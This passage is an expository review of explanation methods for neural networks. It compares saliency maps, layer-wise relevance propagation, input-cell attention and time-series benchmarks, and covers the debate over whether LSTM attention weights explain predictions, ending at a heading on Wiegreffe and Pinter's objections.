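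Du and colleagues checked one explanation more directly by changing the input. An LSTM was 99.97% confident that a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and the decomposition gave "terribly" the largest contribution to this mistake. When they replaced the word with "extremely" or "very", the prediction changed to strongly positive. The explanation had therefore identified a word that the prediction depended on, even though a person would not have picked it as evidence of a bad review.

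### Ranking the methods on LSTMs

Arras, Osman and colleagues compared saliency methods on a task where the correct explanation is known. They trained 50 small LSTMs to subtract the second of two marked numbers in a sequence from the first, ignoring the rest. A correct explanation should give all the relevance to the two marked numbers, and its scores should have a correlation of 100% with the first number and −100% with the second.

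They also removed up to three words from film-review sentences and measured the change in a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy. Removing words that support the correct class should lower accuracy on sentences the network classified correctly, and removing words that count against the correct class should raise accuracy on sentences it misclassified. The last two columns below use a scale where random removal is 0 and a probability-based version of leave-one-out is 100.

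| Method | Correlation with the two numbers (%) | Relevance on the two numbers (%) | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | Not reported | Not reported | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9 and −98.8 | 98.3 | 66 | 31 |
| Leave-one-out, by output score | 99.0 and −69.0 | 25.4 | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 and −50.0 | 49.4 | 92 | 36 |
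| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 98.5 and −99.3 | 99.3 | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 3.1 and −8.4 | 15.0 | 15 | 11 |

Only LRP with the signal rule did well on both tasks. LRP with the proportional rule failed on both, so how LRP treats gates largely determines whether it works on an LSTM. Like the signal rule, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats gates as weights that receive no relevance, because earlier results suggested that LRP works badly otherwise.

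Leave-one-out and contextual decomposition failed on subtraction even though both had near-perfect correlations on addition. An LSTM can add the marked numbers without knowing which came first, but to subtract them it must use its gates to track the order. Arras and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out failed because the network had never seen a sequence with only one marked number. Contextual decomposition splits each hidden state into a part due to the chosen word and a remainder, using a linear approximation that is probably inaccurate when gates are close to 0 or 1.

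The word-removal scores favor leave-one-out, since both the test and the method remove words. LRP's near-equal score for supporting words is therefore impressive. But the subtraction networks had a single hidden unit, and the longest test sequences had 14 steps. The experiments also left out Du and colleagues' decomposition. They left out integrated gradients too, which had done worse than LRP or contextual decomposition in earlier comparisons.

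### How saliency fades over time

Many medical and industrial records are much longer than 14 steps. Ismail and colleagues, whose input-cell attention paper appeared in 2019, showed why saliency can miss the early part of a long sequence. For an output S that depends on the last hidden state, the gradient at step t is a product over all later steps:

∂S/∂xₜ = (∂S/∂h_T) · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁) ⋯ (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

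The paths that run through the network's weight matrices tend to vanish if the matrices shrink the signal at each step. That leaves the direct path along the memory cell, where the gradient is the product of the forget gates:

∂m_T/∂mₜ ≈ f_T ⊙ f_T₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₜ₊₁

When every forget gate is at 0.9, the gradient through the memory cell falls to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps, compared with 61% when every gate is at 0.99. Ismail and colleagues' approximation also includes an output-gate factor at every step, which overstates how much the gradient fades. The memory cell's content passes from one step to the next without going through the output gate, so that gate affects this path only once, at the end.

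The relevance that LRP assigns to an input also fades with distance. In a simplified LSTM, Arras and colleagues show that the relevance of an input T steps back is the value it added to the memory cell, multiplied by each later forget gate and by a constant. The shares kₜ in Du and colleagues' decomposition have a similar effect, so switching to either method doesn't avoid the problem.

However, a faded map may still be correct, because the forget gates that shrink the gradient also shrink the stored content. If only 0.5% of an early value is left in the memory cell, a low score for that value may be accurate. The map is misleading if the prediction still depends on the early input but small changes to that input don't affect the prediction. This can happen when an early pattern has pushed a unit into the flat part of its tanh, much as in the earlier example of a function that rises and then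 levels off.

Arras and colleagues propose changing the LSTM. They fix the forget gate at 1 so that its memory does not decay, and make the candidate values positive so that contributions cannot cancel each other. They also disconnect the gates from the current input, so that the input enters only through the candidate values, to which LRP assigns the relevance. The modified network is easier to explain but less flexible, because it can no longer erase its memory.

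### Input-cell attention

Ismail and colleagues took a different approach and gave the LSTM a shortcut to its earlier inputs. At step t, the network collects all the input vectors so far in a matrix Xₜ with one row per step. It then computes

Aₜ = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ Xₜᵀ))

Pₜ = Aₜ Xₜ

Each row of Aₜ is a set of attention weights over steps 1 to t, so each row of Pₜ is a weighted average of the input vectors. The network can have several rows, and in the experiments it averages them into a single vector. This vector replaces xₜ in the LSTM's gates and candidate value. The rest of the LSTM is unchanged.

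The gradient can now travel from the output at the last step to x₁ through the attention layer, without passing through the steps in between. Attention serves only as a route for gradients, and the explanation Ismail and colleagues show the user is still a saliency map, calculated from the gradient of the output with respect to each input. The attention weights would be awkward to show anyway, because each step has a new set, and x₁ can enter the LSTM 100 times in a 100-step sequence.

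If a hospital already uses a plain LSTM, a saliency map from a second LSTM trained with input-cell attention would not explain the first one's predictions, because the two are different networks.

### Tests on box data

Ismail and colleagues tested the idea on artificial series with 100 time steps and 100 variables. They filled each series with random noise, then added 1 to a block of entries (the box) in one class and subtracted 1 from it in the other. The box was in steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. The table also includes an LSTM with attention over its hidden states.

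| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 / 53.4 | 0.000 / 98.6 | 0.019 / 100.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 / 50.7 | 0.000 / 53.2 | 0.013 / 100.0 |
| LSTM with attention over hidden states | 0.048 / 100.0 | 0.048 / 100.0 | 0.045 / 100.0 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 / 100.0 | 0.124 / 100.0 | 0.110 / 100.0 |

*Match between the saliency map and the data (weighted Jaccard similarity) / accuracy in %.*

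The early-box result is weak evidence that saliency fails in a plain LSTM, even though it looks like the clearest case. The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, close to chance for two classes. It had apparently not learned to use the early box, so a saliency map that shows nothing there may be faithful to the model. The same goes for the bidirectional LSTM on the early and middle boxes.

The middle box is a better test. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, which it could do only by using the box, since everything else was noise. Yet its saliency map scored 0.000. In the example that Ismail and colleagues display, the map highlights only the last few steps, which were noise. The gradients may still have correctly measured sensitivity to small changes, but the map would have misled a user looking for the evidence behind the prediction.

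The scores themselves need some care. Weighted Jaccard similarity compares the saliency Rᵢ of each entry with the size of the input at that entry:

J = Σᵢ min(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ) / Σᵢ max(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ)

A map that copied the size of every input, including the noise, would have a perfect J score of 1. If the box covered 15% of the entries, a map that copied the inputs inside the box and was zero elsewhere would score only about 0.2. J also depends on the scale of the map, so a faint map scores close to zero even if it highlights the right place. The values of 0.103 to 0.124 are therefore better than they look, but J is a poor measure of whether a map separates the box from the noise. Ismail and colleagues also report the distance from an ideal map, in which the box is 1 and everything else is 0. For the middle box, the distance was 1.003 for the LSTM and 0.891 with input-cell attention.

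The fairest comparison is between the two networks with attention, since both classified every series correctly. Input-cell attention scored more than twice as high as attention over hidden states at every box position. But the benefits didn't add up when the two were combined, and a network with both scored only 0.014 on the middle box.

Attention over hidden states also gives gradients a direct path from the output to every hidden state. Studies that compare attention weights with gradients use networks with an attention layer, so fading should distort their gradients less than in an LSTM that predicts from its last hidden state.

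Ismail and colleagues tested whether the improvement comes entirely from attention at the last few steps. If it did, removing attention from the earlier steps would make no difference. When they applied input-cell attention only at the last 10 steps of the middle-box task, saliency lasted longer than in a plain LSTM but still vanished further back. Attention at the earlier steps therefore matters too, though they show the saliency map for only one example. The result also complicates their explanation of why the method works. Attention at the last step already connects the output to every input, so the network must need more than a direct connection and also has to learn to put weight on the right inputs.

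### Brain scans

Ismail and colleagues also trained both networks to tell which task a person was performing from a series of brain scans. Each series covered the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so a good saliency map should highlight the task period. But for the plain LSTM, more than 70% of the features ranked in the top 10% came from the rest period.

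Removing the 10% of features that each network's own saliency map ranked highest lowered accuracy by 2 points for the plain LSTM and 9.5 points for the network with input-cell attention. The difference may simply reflect that the input-cell network is more sensitive to missing data. Testing both sets of features on the plain LSTM avoids this problem. Removing the features that the input-cell network ranked highest lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6 points, three times as much as removing those from its own map. The plain LSTM must therefore have relied on features that its own saliency map ranked too low.

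This is strong evidence against the gradient as an explanation of that LSTM, but not against every saliency method. Ismail and colleagues used the gradient to represent more complex methods, citing a proof by Ancona and colleagues that many of those methods amount to modified gradients. But in an LSTM, LRP with the signal rule is not equivalent to gradient times input. It also did much better than either gradient method in the word-removal test.

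### The 2020 benchmark and temporal saliency rescaling

In the same group's next study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared ten saliency methods, including integrated gradients, leave-one-out and several approximations of SHAP. They applied the methods to an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a Transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which processes a series with filters instead of a recurrent state. They created 70 artificial datasets with 50 steps and 50 variables, varying the shape and position of the informative block and the kind of noise around it. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%, which rules out the problem with the early-box test.

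For each method, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring entries with new noise from the same source, so that the masked series still resembled the training data, and measured how much accuracy fell. They also calculated precision (how much of the highlighted saliency fell on informative entries) and recall (how much of the informative block the method found).

In the LSTM, masking the entries that the saliency methods ranked highest did not reduce accuracy clearly faster than masking entries at random. Redundancy could explain part of this, because a network may still classify correctly from the unmasked part of a large block. But it can't explain all of it, because masking by the gradient or a smoothed version of it did reduce accuracy steeply in the convolutional network. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method did.

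Across networks, the saliency methods usually found the right time steps but not the right variables within them. When one variable scored high at a time step, nearly all the others did too. This is a serious limitation for a doctor who wants to know which measurement raised a patient's risk. Ismail and colleagues found that the saliency maps became accurate when a convolutional network treated the whole series as an image, but they did not determine the mathematical cause of the problem.

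Temporal saliency rescaling, their remedy, scores steps and variables separately. It works on top of any saliency method R:

step score = total change in the map R when step t is masked

variable score = total change in the map R when variable i is masked

final score = step score × variable score

The method calculates variable scores only for steps whose own score is above a cut-off and sets the rest to zero. For the convolutional network, combining it with the gradient raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was in the middle of the series, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved. The improvement is moderate and requires much more computation, since a series with 50 steps and 50 variables could require more than 2,500 saliency maps instead of one.

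In the masking test, the methods that caused the steepest loss of accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall. A single test can therefore be misleading, since removing a few entries that the network depends on can ruin its predictions even if the method has missed most of the informative block.

### Benchmarks since 2024

Recent studies still rank the methods very differently, partly because they measure faithfulness in different ways. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that the usual removal test is biased against methods that find evidence both for and against a prediction. Suppose that removing one input lowers the predicted probability by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3. Removing both leaves the probability unchanged, so the test treats them as unimportant. It would rate two minor inputs as more important if removing each lowered the probability by 0.05,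 because removing both would lower it by 0.1.

Jang and colleagues therefore remove inputs one at a time and add up the size of every change. In this example, the totals are 0.6 and 0.1. They applied the measure to a single-layer GRU that predicts deaths in intensive care. Integrated gradients scored 0.342 after 50 removals, compared with 0.204 for the best of the recent methods designed for time series. FIT, which had beaten integrated gradients in Tonekaboni and colleagues' test, scored only 0.015. But when Jang and colleagues removed 20% of the same network's inputs at once, several of the recent methods did much better than integrated gradients.

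The cancellation problem is real, but the new measure is also biased because it counts every movement back and forth. A method could raise its score by alternating between inputs that support the prediction and inputs that oppose it. For this reason, Jang and colleagues warn against using signs to order the inputs. Their method, TIMING, leaves random segments of the series at their real values while integrated gradients scales the rest up from zero. This keeps the inputs more realistic and raised the score from 0.342 to 0.366, but the contributions no longer add up to the change in output.

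Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about simple methods. They compared 11 methods on five forecasting networks, one of them recurrent, using electricity-use data, road-traffic data and the same intensive-care database. Leave-one-out, which they call feature ablation, ranked second on all three datasets, while integrated gradients ranked fourth to eighth. A version of leave-one-out had scored only 0.016 on Jang and colleagues' measure, so how these two methods rank depends on the network, how inputs are removed and how change is measured.

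Temporal saliency rescaling ranked third to fifth, while WinTSR ranked first on all three datasets. On the intensive-care data, removing the top inputs chosen by temporal saliency rescaling damaged the recurrent network's predictions more than removing those chosen by any other method (0.79, compared with 0.52 for WinTSR). But keeping only the top inputs from temporal saliency rescaling preserved the predictions worst (0.87, compared with 0.32, where lower is better). WinTSR also multiplies a step score by a variable score, but it measures the change in the prediction rather than in a saliency map, which made it 32 to 367 times faster.

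Some researchers doubt that better scores can solve the problem. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores cannot faithfully explain a time-series model's overall behavior, and proposes judging explanations by a graph of dependencies instead. In *AnchorMoE* (2026), Xie, Tan and colleagues object that saliency methods are separate from the calculation they explain. Their network's prediction is an exact sum of contributions from segments of the series. As with RETAIN, the sum doesn't show how the prediction would change if a segment were missing. The network compares each segment with the average of all segments before scoring it, so removing one can change the contributions of the others.

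Two studies from 2026 compared attention directly with saliency, though not in recurrent networks. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) explained forecasts from MOMENT, a large pretrained model for time series. It replaced the past time steps that each method ranked highest with average values. A forecast passed the test if this changed it by at least a minimum amount and by clearly more than control removals did.

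| Method | Industrial monitoring | Exchange rates | Epidemiology | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |

*Percentage of forecast steps that passed.*

Attention was close to random on three of the four datasets, while integrated gradients did far better. On the weather data, attention did slightly better than integrated gradients.

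*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) found a similar contrast in systems that recommend the next item to a user. On its scale, scores near −1 indicate a faithful ranking and positive scores a misleading one. Integrated gradients scored below −0.9 in every test on two established recommendation models. A method that traces attention weights had scores ranging from −0.944 for one of these models to +0.930 for a basic Transformer.

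## Should attention agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace used two saliency methods, gradients and leave-one-out, to check attention. Their first premise is that faithful attention weights should rank words in much the same order as these methods do. In BiLSTMs the rankings matched only loosely, which they counted against attention. (In other experiments they shuffled or replaced the weights to see whether the predictions changed.)

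### How Jain and Wallace compared the rankings

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs with an attention layer to classify texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave every word in a test example three scores:

- its attention weight
- its gradient score, |∇ₜf(x) · xₜ|, which is gradient times input without the sign
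- its leave-one-out score, the total variation distance (TVD) between the predictions with and without the word, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities

Dropping the signs makes the comparison fair, because attention weights cannot be negative. For the gradient score, Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights constant, to measure how much the output changes when a word changes slightly but the attention stays as shown in the heatmap. For leave-one-out, the network recalculates everything, including the attention weights, after the word is removed.

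They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. For comparison, they also trained networks with an encoder that processes each word separately.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Non-mixing encoder, attention and gradients |
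|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences about films (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball and hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Discharge summaries, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions that require two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

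*Average Kendall's tau. Ranges cover the different classes.*

The correlations in the BiLSTM are weak but real. On film reviews, the correlation was statistically significant for nearly every example. On the newsgroup posts, attention and gradients agreed on only 54% to 57% of word pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlations are weak because the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

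Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention on every dataset except SNLI. On average, the tau between them was about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients, and over 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out.

Jain and Wallace also report better agreement on two datasets where a few words reliably indicate the positive class. In tweets about the side effects of drugs, the tau between attention and leave-one-out was 0.40 for the positive class and 0.29 for the negative one. But in discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, it was lower for the positive class (0.38) than for the negative one (0.44), so reliable words can't fully explain the better agreement.

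In the best-known reply to the paper, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call this experiment "convincing" and criticize the experiments that replaced the weights instead. They excluded the newsgroup posts from their own tests because a network with equal attention weights classified them almost as well as one with learned weights. The very low correlations on that dataset may therefore occur because adjusting the weights during training could do little to improve classification.

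### Hospital notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the comparison of attention with gradients on the notes that doctors and nurses write during a hospital stay. The networks predicted readmission, death within a year, complications after hip or knee surgery, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. Patients' notes averaged between 2,600 and 3,900 words. Tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 with an LSTM encoder and 0.55 to 0.89 with a non-mixing encoder.

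Adding attention raised the LSTM's AUC by 8 to 13 points. But Jain and colleagues did not test equal attention weights, so part of the gain could come from giving the output layer access to all the hidden states. Even with attention, the LSTM was about as accurate as logistic regression on word counts.

They then passed the absolute values of that logistic regression's coefficients through a softmax and used the results as attention weights. When they trained the LSTM with these fixed weights, its AUC stayed within 0.03 of the original on every task. The learned weights often looked quite different from the fixed ones. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that its learned weights rank the words correctly, since a ranking from a much simpler model worked about equally well.

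### What Kendall's tau counts

Kendall's tau weights every pair of words equally, even when neither word matters. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" 1.00. Another gives the same six words scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01 and gives "great" 0.80. The two heatmaps would look alike, but tau is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order, is 0.99.

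The problem grows with the length of the text. The average IMDb review in Jain and Wallace's data has 179 words. If two methods agree perfectly on the ten most important words and rank the other 169 at random, their expected tau is only 0.11. If they instead agree on the order of the 169 unimportant words, but one method puts the other's top ten at the bottom, tau is 0.79. A tau of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence of whether attention finds the words a user would look at.

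Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem and give two answers. First, noise from irrelevant words should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, but those two measures agree with each other better than either agrees with attention. Second, attention correlates well with both measures in the non-mixing encoder, which it should not do if tau were mostly noise.

Whether attention should agree with other measures of importance is unsettled. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a word, so they can rank even words with tiny effects similarly. Attention could agree with them on the important words and differ only on the rest.

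The second answer is weaker still, because in a non-mixing encoder the attention weight is built into both measures. As before, write pₜ for the push of word t, and p̄ for the attention-weighted average push. When the encoder doesn't mix words,

gradient with attention fixed = αₜ × (slope of pₜ with respect to word t)

change in output when word t is deleted = αₜ / (1 − αₜ) × (p̄ − pₜ)

A word with a tiny weight gets a tiny score on both measures, so even the irrelevant words tend to fall in the same order. The high correlations thus do not show that noise is harmless in a BiLSTM, where the gradient for one word adds up effects on the hidden states at every position:

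gradient for word i with attention fixed = Σₜ αₜ × (slope of pₜ with respect to word i)

A recurrent encoder mixes information across words, so a word can affect the output through many attention weights besides its own. Comparing it with encoders that process each word separately shows that a weight tends to track a word's effect when it multiplies a vector that depends on that word alone, and that mixing weakens this link.

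Even without mixing, attention only partly matches saliency methods. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a classifier with a single layer of Transformer-style attention and found that attention and saliency methods can give quite different explanations. For one review, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only attention ranked "popular" first.

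### Can saliency methods serve as the standard?

Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out are not "ground truth", and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. Their case is that attention correlates poorly with several reasonable measures at once.

But one reasonable measure can agree with a set of attention weights while another disagrees. Suppose the three steps of the earlier example are words in a non-mixing network, and each push is a linear function of the word's embedding. The attention weights rank the words 1, 2, 3. Leave-one-out gives changes of 0.63, 0.41 and 0.15, which is the same order, so tau is 1. Gradient times input with attention fixed gives 0.07, 0.40 and 0.10, which ranks the words 3, 1, 2, so tau is −0.33. The measures differ because only leave-one-out redistributes a deleted word's attention to the other words.

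Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether saliency methods agree with each other well enough to serve as a standard. They compared attention with integrated gradients and four other methods on a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and on DistilBERT, a small Transformer. One of the four, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on copies of the text with words masked. Another, DeepLIFT, compares the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a baseline input. The other two approximate SHAP, one using integrated gradients and the other using DeepLIFT.

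| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention with the others | BiLSTM, the others with each other | DistilBERT, attention with the others | DistilBERT, the others with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Single sentences about films (SST-2) | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
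| Question pairs (Quora) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

*Average Kendall's tau, leaving out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version.*

In DistilBERT, the saliency methods agreed with each other even less than they agreed with attention. If explanations were judged by agreement, nearly all of these methods would fail. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge explanations unless they know the correct ranking. They argue that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so different rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, if two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it isn't clear which word should rank higher.

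This is a good argument against the premise in general, but the BiLSTM results for single texts support Jain and Wallace. In those results, the saliency methods had an average tau of 0.66 with each other, and attention was the outlier. On SNLI, which was also the exception in Jain and Wallace's comparison, attention agreed with the saliency methods slightly better than those methods agreed with each other.

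However, agreement among saliency methods varies between studies. Neely and colleagues found a tau of 0.73 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for a BiLSTM with additive attention on IMDb reviews, but Jukić and colleagues found only 0.28 with the same type of model and dataset. The two groups used different word embeddings, and Neely and colleagues left out long reviews, but neither paper establishes what caused the gap. Jukić and colleagues' figure rose to 0.60 with Pearson's correlation, so much of the apparent disagreement came from how the methods ranked words with similar scores.

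Attention and saliency methods may still disagree under a different measure of correlation. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a fuller version of their study, reports similar results with Pearson's correlation. Since Pearson's correlation depends heavily on the words with large scores, this suggests that attention and saliency also differ on relevant words. But they also show a sentence in which almost every method highlights "technically", although the average tau is 0.01. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this problem, but they point out that nobody has a systematic way to choose how many.

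Jukić and colleagues instead argue that a trained model has only one true ranking of its inputs for each prediction, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. That holds only if the methods measure the same thing. In the earlier investment example, sensitivity and contribution rank the two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. The argument is stronger when integrated gradients and DeepLIFT disagree, because both divide the change in the model's output from a baseline among the inputs.

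Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests in the 2021 version. In the 2022 version, they also recommended checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Mutual information with the output

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a much more favourable result by comparing attention with a property of the hidden states instead of the words. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their method has four steps:

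1. Rank the hidden states in each test example by attention weight.
2. Collect the top-ranked states from all examples in one group, the second-ranked states in another, and so on.
3. Estimate the mutual information between each group and the model's outputs, after sorting the states into 50 to 200 clusters.
4. Check whether the groups with more attention also have more mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily.

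Tau averaged 0.92 for BiLSTMs with additive attention. Across all encoders, it averaged 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for the dot-product attention used in Transformers. When Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states of a trained BiLSTM and trained a new attention layer on them, tau stayed as high or rose. When they instead froze the attention weights and trained new hidden states, tau fell on every dataset, by as much as 1.70 on one question-answering task. The attention layer had therefore learned to find informative states.

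This doesn't contradict Jain and Wallace's figure of 0.37 for film reviews, because the two studies rank different things. Wen and colleagues list the missing link from hidden states back to words as a limitation. Their tau also describes averages over a whole test set. It shows that first-ranked states are generally more informative than tenth-ranked ones, but it could be high even if attention often picked the wrong state in individual reviews. A state can also contain information about the output without the output layer relying on it.

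One of Wen and colleagues' own results shows that we can learn little about words from this tau. They trained second networks to make the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible. On news articles, the attention weights of the two networks were almost as far apart as the measure of difference allows, but tau fell by only 0.05. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that two very different heatmaps of the same article can both pass the test, perhaps because the second network stores the information at other positions.

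Attention correlated less with other measures of importance in models whose attention weights were nearly equal. Wen and colleagues replaced the softmax with a Gumbel-softmax, which spreads the weights further apart, and the correlation (tau) rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models. Small differences between weights are therefore the least reliable part of a heatmap.

### Speech and language models since 2025

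The debate has since moved to models that are not recurrent. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that transcribe or translate speech. These models have a Conformer encoder, which combines Transformer layers with convolutions, and a Transformer decoder. Cross-attention gives each encoder output a weight for every word the decoder produces, much like attention in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation network.

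Papi and colleagues used a saliency method as the standard. It hides random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measures how the predicted word probabilities change. This took about 27 hours for the smallest model, while transcribing the same test set took two and a half minutes and also produced the attention weights. They chose Pearson's correlation over Kendall's tau because the order of sounds that barely matter is arbitrary.

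Averaged over the decoder's layers, cross-attention had correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 with the saliency of the input. Squaring these, the usual way to convert correlations to shares, gives 24% to 40% of the variation in saliency. Papi and colleagues instead read the correlations themselves as percentages, so their conclusion that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance is generous.

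The study also separates two causes of the mismatch that Jain and Wallace's experiment did not. Papi and colleagues calculated a second saliency map by hiding encoder outputs, the vectors that the attention weights multiply. The correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Mixing in the encoder therefore explains some of the mismatch, but the weights are an incomplete guide even to the importance of the vectors they multiply. Attention also did worse than saliency when the researchers removed the parts of the recording that each method ranked highest. It scored 41.2, compared with 52.9 for a saliency map at the same resolution and 91.3 for the full saliency map.

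In language models, attention can agree better with other measures of importance after heavy averaging. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, added up the attention that each word received in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Transformer, over all attention heads and all positions in a document. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.53 with a gradient-based measure of each word's influence on the outputs. Multiplying each attention weight by the size of the vector it applies to raised the correlation to 0.64.

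These totals describe a word's influence on predictions across a whole document, so they do not explain any single prediction. Part of the correlation may also come from the text rather than the model's attention. Maiorca and colleagues measured word influence in two kinds of language model without attention layers, and it matched the attention totals of Transformers about as well as a Transformer's own word influence did.

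## Should a different attention change the prediction?

Jain and Wallace argue, as their second premise, that if a network makes the same prediction with a very different set of attention weights, the original weights do not explain the prediction. This premise does not need a saliency method as a standard.

Jain and Wallace illustrate the premise with the film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The network gave the review a 1% probability of being positive, and its heatmap highlighted "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", the probability was still 1%. They reason that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either is misleading.

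### Shuffled weights

In their first experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions in the text. They did this 100 times for each test example and recorded the median change in the prediction, measured by TVD, which for a yes-or-no question is the change in probability. The median change for the film review was 0.006.

Shuffling the attention also barely changed many other predictions, even when one word had a large share of it. These cases are the most troubling for users, because a heatmap with one bright word suggests that the prediction depends on that word. Shuffling can have little effect because the hidden states affect the output in similar ways.

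The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot in positive cases. Jain and Wallace suspect that the predicted probability drops when attention moves away from the few words that reliably indicate diabetes.

A small change in probability can correspond to a larger change in the output before σ. A probability of 1% corresponds to an output of about −4.6, and changing that probability by 0.006 moves the output to about −4.1 or −5.5. In the earlier three-step example, where the probability was closer to 50%, a change of 0.5 in the output would move the probability by more than ten percentage points. Some predictions may therefore barely change when the weights are shuffled because their probabilities were already very close to 0 or 1, even if the weights affect the output.

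### A search for different weights

The second experiment looked for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights by their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that have no position in common. For each test example, they searched for new weights α′ that

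maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α′), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

where α is the original set of weights and ŷ(α) is the prediction it produces. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. The search looked for several such sets at once and also kept them far from one another.

For many examples, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. Positive diabetes cases were again an exception. The difficulty of finding alternatives depended only slightly on whether the original attention was concentrated on a few words.

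The search has a lot of freedom. The new weights must add up to 1 and give nearly the same output, which amounts to two equations. An average IMDb review has 179 weights, so there are usually many solutions. Even the three-step example has one that looks very different:

| Step | Push on the output | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.457 |
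| 3 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.543 |

Both sets of weights give an output of 0.37, with a JSD of 0.35 between them. Yet the output in this example depends strongly on the weights, since shuffling the original ones can put the probability of "positive" anywhere from 38% to 79%. Finding a second set of weights with the same output is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't matter. It would be stronger evidence if most random changes to the weights had no effect, which the first experiment measured.

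### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

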